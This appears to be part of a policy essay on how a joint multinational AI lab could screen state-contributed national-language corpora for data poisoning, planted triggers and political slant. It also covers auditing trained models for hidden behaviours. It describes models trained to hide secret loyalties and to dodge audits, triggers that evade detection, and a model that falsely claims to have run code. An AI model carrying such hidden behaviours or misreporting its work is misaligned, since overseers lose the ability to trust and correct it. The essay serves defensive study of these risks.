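The total chance of poisoning stays at 5% only if each corpus has no more than about a 0.5% chance of being poisoned. If the partners start with a 5% suspicion of a corpus, a review would need about a 90% chance of catching the poison to bring that down to 0.5%. Few reviews of a scarce language could do that, so the partners should also consider what the model is for. They might accept an 18% total chance for a model that answers questions about school subjects, but not for one that writes software for their ministries.

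### Who decides when the contributing state has a vote

Voting rules that work for budgets work badly for deciding whether to admit a corpus. If the decision requires consensus, the contributing state can block the refusal of its own corpus. If a simple majority decides, a bloc of rivals can exclude a clean corpus. Two members with doubtful corpora can also agree to vote for each other's.

The partners can remove much of the temptation by voting on the standards before anyone delivers text. The contributing state should take part in that vote, because it will have to meet whatever standard it sets for others. When its own corpus comes up, it should present its case and answer questions but not vote.

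Suppose the lab has nine members, and the eight other than the contributing state vote on each corpus. Admitting the corpus to the shared model takes six votes, and so does refusing it. If neither side reaches six, the corpus goes into a separate model. Three rivals could then keep it out of the shared model but could not stop the state from getting a model in its own language. Three allies could prevent a refusal, but they could not get the corpus into the shared model by themselves. A technical panel would publish the detection rates and the share of documents that readers could not judge, so any member voting against the evidence would do so openly.

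This rule would only give the other partners a less drastic option than refusal. It would not stop a state that supplies much of the lab's money or computing from threatening to leave.

### News in a language that two rivals share

Suppose two rival members share a language, and one supplies two million newspaper articles printed between 1990 and 2020. The other's libraries and media-monitoring services have kept many of the same newspapers, so software can compare the supplied articles with these independent copies. This rules out a planted trigger in any article that matches its copy.

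If 90% of the articles match, 200,000 remain for people to read. At three minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or 100 hours each for 100 readers, and a lab can find that many readers of a widely shared language. The lab should pair the rival's nationals with readers from elsewhere and have new readers check disputed flags, since the rival's government would like the corpus to fail review. Machine translation adds little when so many people can read the original.

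Matching can show that an article is genuine, but it doesn't address slant, because a genuine article may still have been scripted by the government. The lab can limit slant by capping the articles on disputed subjects and drawing them at random. It is sensible to admit the corpus under this cap and apply the same rule to the rival state's newspapers.

The main remaining risk is a model that has learned two partisan accounts. An ordinary-looking trigger could also survive among the unmatched articles.

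### Literature in a language with a large community abroad

Suppose a second state supplies 4,000 novels and poetry collections in a language that several million emigrants and their descendants speak. Printed editions are again the main check. If university and community libraries abroad hold 3,200 of the titles, software can list the differences between each file and a scan of the foreign copy, and readers need to check only those differences, many of which will be scanning errors.

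People need to read the other 800 books in full. At 100,000 words per book and 250 words a minute, this would take about 5,300 hours, or a little over 100 hours each for 50 emigrant readers. The lab can admit the matched books immediately and hold back the rest until someone has read them.

Reviewing the books in translation adds little, because translation tends to lose planted allusions. Admitting only a translation would be worse still, since the partners want these books for their language. A cap would affect few books unless many of them are historical novels about a disputed war.

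Waight and colleagues describe states influencing training data through censorship as well as coordinated publishing. If a state has left every author it banned out of a corpus, a reviewer could approve every book without noticing. A librarian abroad could find the gap in an afternoon by checking the list of titles against a bibliography, and the lab could then add the missing authors from foreign editions.

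Most of the remaining risk is in works never published abroad. Emigrant readers may miss a recent coded insult in a new novel, and they may all miss the same one if they left the country in the same decade.

### A ministry archive in a dialect that no outsider reads

Suppose a third state supplies 200,000 police and ministry documents in a border dialect that no outside reader knows and no translation system has had enough text to learn. There are no published copies abroad to compare the archive with. A few hundred poisoned documents would be about one in 800.

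Nearly all the lab's measures fail together. Capping the corpus's share of the training data would leave triggers in place, and the cap would have to be very tight to reduce slant much. Software could still remove duplicates and list odd strings, but in a dialect with no outside text the list would include almost every word, because almost none of them appear anywhere else.

A failed measurement can be mistaken for a pass. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes automated tests for spotting junk in Slovak web text. When the researchers ran the software on eleven other languages, it marked all seven Slovak tests as out of scope and ran only two checks that do not depend on language. It also gave no score when the data lacked the information a test needed, because a zero would have looked like a clean result. A joint lab's report on the archive should likewise use "not measured"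 wherever that is true.

In this case, the lab can protect the shared model by keeping the archive out of its training data and adapting a separate model to the archive for the state. The lab could also pay linguists to learn the dialect from people who have left the region, then reconsider the archive in a few years.

Using a separate model protects the partners but not the people who speak the dialect. If the border region is home to a minority, its members may get a model that learned to describe them from police files. The partners should at least require the operator to tell users where the model's training data came from.

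### Asking the same questions in two languages

After training, a lab can check for slant without reading the corpus by asking the model the same questions in the contributed language and in another language, usually English, and comparing the answers. If the contributed text has pulled the model towards the state's view, the answers in the contributed language should favour the state more often.

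Waight and colleagues blinded their comparison of GPT-3.5's answers by translating each answer into the other language and showing each pair in one language, chosen at random. Their nine judges found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to its subject 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time on 191 questions about other subjects, which the team treats as no different from guessing.

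The control questions matter because Chinese answers might simply sound warmer about everything. A lab can subtract them:

slant gap = share favouring the contributed language on the state's subjects − the same share on control questions.

Here the gap is 75.3 − 52.8 = 22.5 percentage points.

The number of questions determines how small a slant the lab can detect. With 400 questions, a model with no slant would score between about 45% and 55% by chance nineteen times out of twenty. To narrow that range to between 48% and 52%, the lab would need about 2,400 questions.

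The lab does not have to hire people to judge every pair of answers. When the same team had an AI model judge answers to a similar set of questions, GPT-3.5's Chinese answers won 72.6% of the time, close to the figure from human judges. The team also used three people's labels on a sample of the pairs to correct the model's errors, which changed the results little.

A lab that asked only about the contributing state would miss a slant towards its allies or against its neighbours. In several models, answers in Chinese were more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but answers in Chinese about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

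The 37-country study by Waight and colleagues gives some idea of the normal gap, because the gap widened as press freedom fell. The pattern held when the team compared against Spanish or Chinese rather than English, but did not appear when they asked about the United States or China instead of the country whose language they were using.

This also means that a gap is evidence of bias in the model, but not of intent. An ordinary collection of newspapers from a state with tightly controlled media would produce a gap even if the state had delivered it in good faith. The test is also hard to interpret in a language that two rival states share. The team used only languages exclusive to one state, to reduce interference from other states' media.

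Matching answers in both languages don't prove that a model is balanced either. Waight and colleagues warn that companies could remove the difference without removing the influence, by fine-tuning heavily or translating questions behind the scenes. A joint lab can run the test before and after fine-tuning. Unlike outside researchers, it can also train two smaller models, one with the state's text and one without, and compare their answers in English. That would reveal a slant that had reached both languages.

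Native speakers should write the questions. Oppong and colleagues compared literal machine translations of harmful English requests, corrected by native speakers, with versions of the same requests that native speakers had reworded to suit local culture. In Hausa and Twi, the literal translations generally produced more of the internal pattern linked to the models' refusals of harmful English requests. A test that uses only translated questions could therefore make a model look safer than it would be in actual use. The lab may have nobody who can write questions in the border dialect.

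The test would almost certainly miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because a poisoned model answers normally in both languages when the trigger is absent. The exception is a backdoor triggered by the language itself, which Li and colleagues describe using German as the example. Questions in that language would set it off, but the lab would notice only if some of them concerned the planted behaviour.

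### Searching a model for behaviour that nobody has seen

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested how often an auditor could find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. They built 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent with ten guesses per model found the right behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat. It succeeded 58.0% of the time with the best extra tool, which had another model write many opening texts for the suspect model to continue.

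The agent did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, at over 80% with that tool. This result may not carry over to national-language corpora, though they also consist of documents, because the study's documents openly described the behaviour and a state planting a fault would have no reason to do that.

Narrower behaviour is much harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of the intended conversations. Auditors tried five ways of questioning the models. They never exposed the loyalty when they did not know which politician it favoured, and when they did know, they succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the model and method.

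A joint lab starts with an advantage over those auditors because it knows who supplied the text and can guess whom a planted loyalty would favour. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing combinations of likely beneficiaries and likely circumstances. Testing ten beneficiaries in 30 circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 6,000 conversations. The low detection rates suggest that even this would miss many loyalties.

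Finding a trigger is a separate problem. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 poisoned models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the weights and knows what behaviour to look for, but has neither the trigger nor the training data. Three methods that search for a trigger using the model's internal calculations never recovered it. Trying candidate strings one by one worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the team had put the true trigger on the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens. Covering every trigger made of two of those tokens would take a list of about 576 million.

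Sampling text from a model is not a reliable way to find its trigger either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test in which a poisoned model generated 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

A joint lab again has an advantage because it holds the text. It can take the list of strings found only in the state's documents and try each one on the model. Testing 20,000 strings with 150 questions each would take three million short answers. That makes the search long but feasible, though only for triggers that look unusual.

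Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, avoid the need for a trigger. They briefly train the suspect model on blatant examples of a behaviour while letting only a small share of its adjustable weights change, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behaviour hidden inside it picks it up easily, and other models mostly do not. The score is

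R = behaviour shown when few weights can change / behaviour shown when all can change.

The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but ordinary questions did not reveal this. When only 5% of the weights could change, it scored 0.64 for this behaviour. It scored 0 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search had found in it.

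The auditor still has to guess the behaviour, but examples on a related subject were enough for seven of the AuditBench models. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. A joint lab could compare the shared model with a smaller one trained without the state's text and look for behaviours such as praising the state or writing insecure code.

Examining a model's internal activity is a less advanced way to find unknown faults. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features almost perfectly separated prompts with a language-switching trigger from those without it, but the researchers already knew the trigger. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), software that identifies languages from the model's middle layers missed a similar trigger entirely.

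These audits appear to have used mainly English prompts. Li and colleagues note that even basic findings about backdoors that spread between languages still need checking in low-resource languages and dialects. A lab can test its auditors by having a separate team plant a harmless trigger in the national language in a trial model and counting how often the auditors find it. According to *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, at least three projects, including the open model Apertus, have already planted harmless triggers during pretraining to study them.

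### Reading the text or testing the model

Some evidence favours shifting effort from reviewing the text to testing the model. When Draganov and colleagues told an AI judge exactly how their poisoning method worked, it flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. But questioning a model that had learned to like Ronald Reagan raised suspicion in every evaluation, compared with 30% for a clean model. Testing the model also covers text from every source at once, so it can reveal a slant that comes from the mixture rather than from any single document. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider systematic political bias the least worrying kind of hidden fault because standard tests detect it fairly easily.

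Lamerton and Roger found that the loyalty their questioning missed was visible in the training data. They had an AI model rate how concerning 100 random training conversations were, on a scale from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When 3.125% of the data was poisoned, one of the three conversations with the top rating was.

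That comparison makes text review look better than it is, because the poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts and made up a far larger share of the data than a careful state would need. At the lowest share, the monitor gave its top rating to two of roughly 97 clean conversations. At that rate, it would flag about 54,000 clean documents in the worked example's 2.6 million, along with perhaps 90 of the 260 poisoned ones. The estimate rests on three conversations, so it is very rough. But reading 54,000 documents takes 2,700 hours, compared with 130,000 for the whole corpus. The monitor would save that time if it worked as well in the national language, which nobody has shown.

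The two studies disagree because they tested different planted faults. Reading the corpus catches openly harmful text, even when it affects the model only in rare circumstances, while questioning the model catches a general preference that leaves no visible trace in the text. Neither reliably catches a backdoor that leaves no visible trace. When Draganov and colleagues tied their hidden preference to a trigger, questioning the model worked much less well.

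Removing a suspicious document before training costs almost nothing, whereas a lab that finds a fault afterwards may have to repeat training, the most expensive stage of its work. Banerjee and Aarne treat checks before and after training as complementary, along with securing the lab's computers and monitoring the model in use. They also note that sampling and manual inspection become less effective as datasets grow.

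If a joint lab has outside readers who can review the corpus, it should spend most of its effort on the text and use model tests mainly to look for slant. If there are no such readers, more model testing is a poor substitute, because the tests are weakest against the faults that readers would have been most likely to notice, such as an odd phrase repeated in a few hundred reports. In that case, the lab should keep the text out of the shared model rather than admit it and rely on an audit.

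Before committing to the full run, the lab can train two small models, one with the doubtful corpus and one without, and compare them. A slant in the model trained with the corpus is a good reason to tighten the cap. Finding no slant is weaker evidence that the corpus is safe, because faults have tended to spread between languages more in more capable models.

If a fault still appears after the full run, the lab can train directly against it, which it couldn't do with an unknown fault. Souly and colleagues almost removed a language-switching backdoor from one model this way. The lab could then test whether the fault returns when prompts are worded differently. If it does, the lab would have to withhold the model or train again without the corpus, and the partners should agree beforehand who would pay for that.
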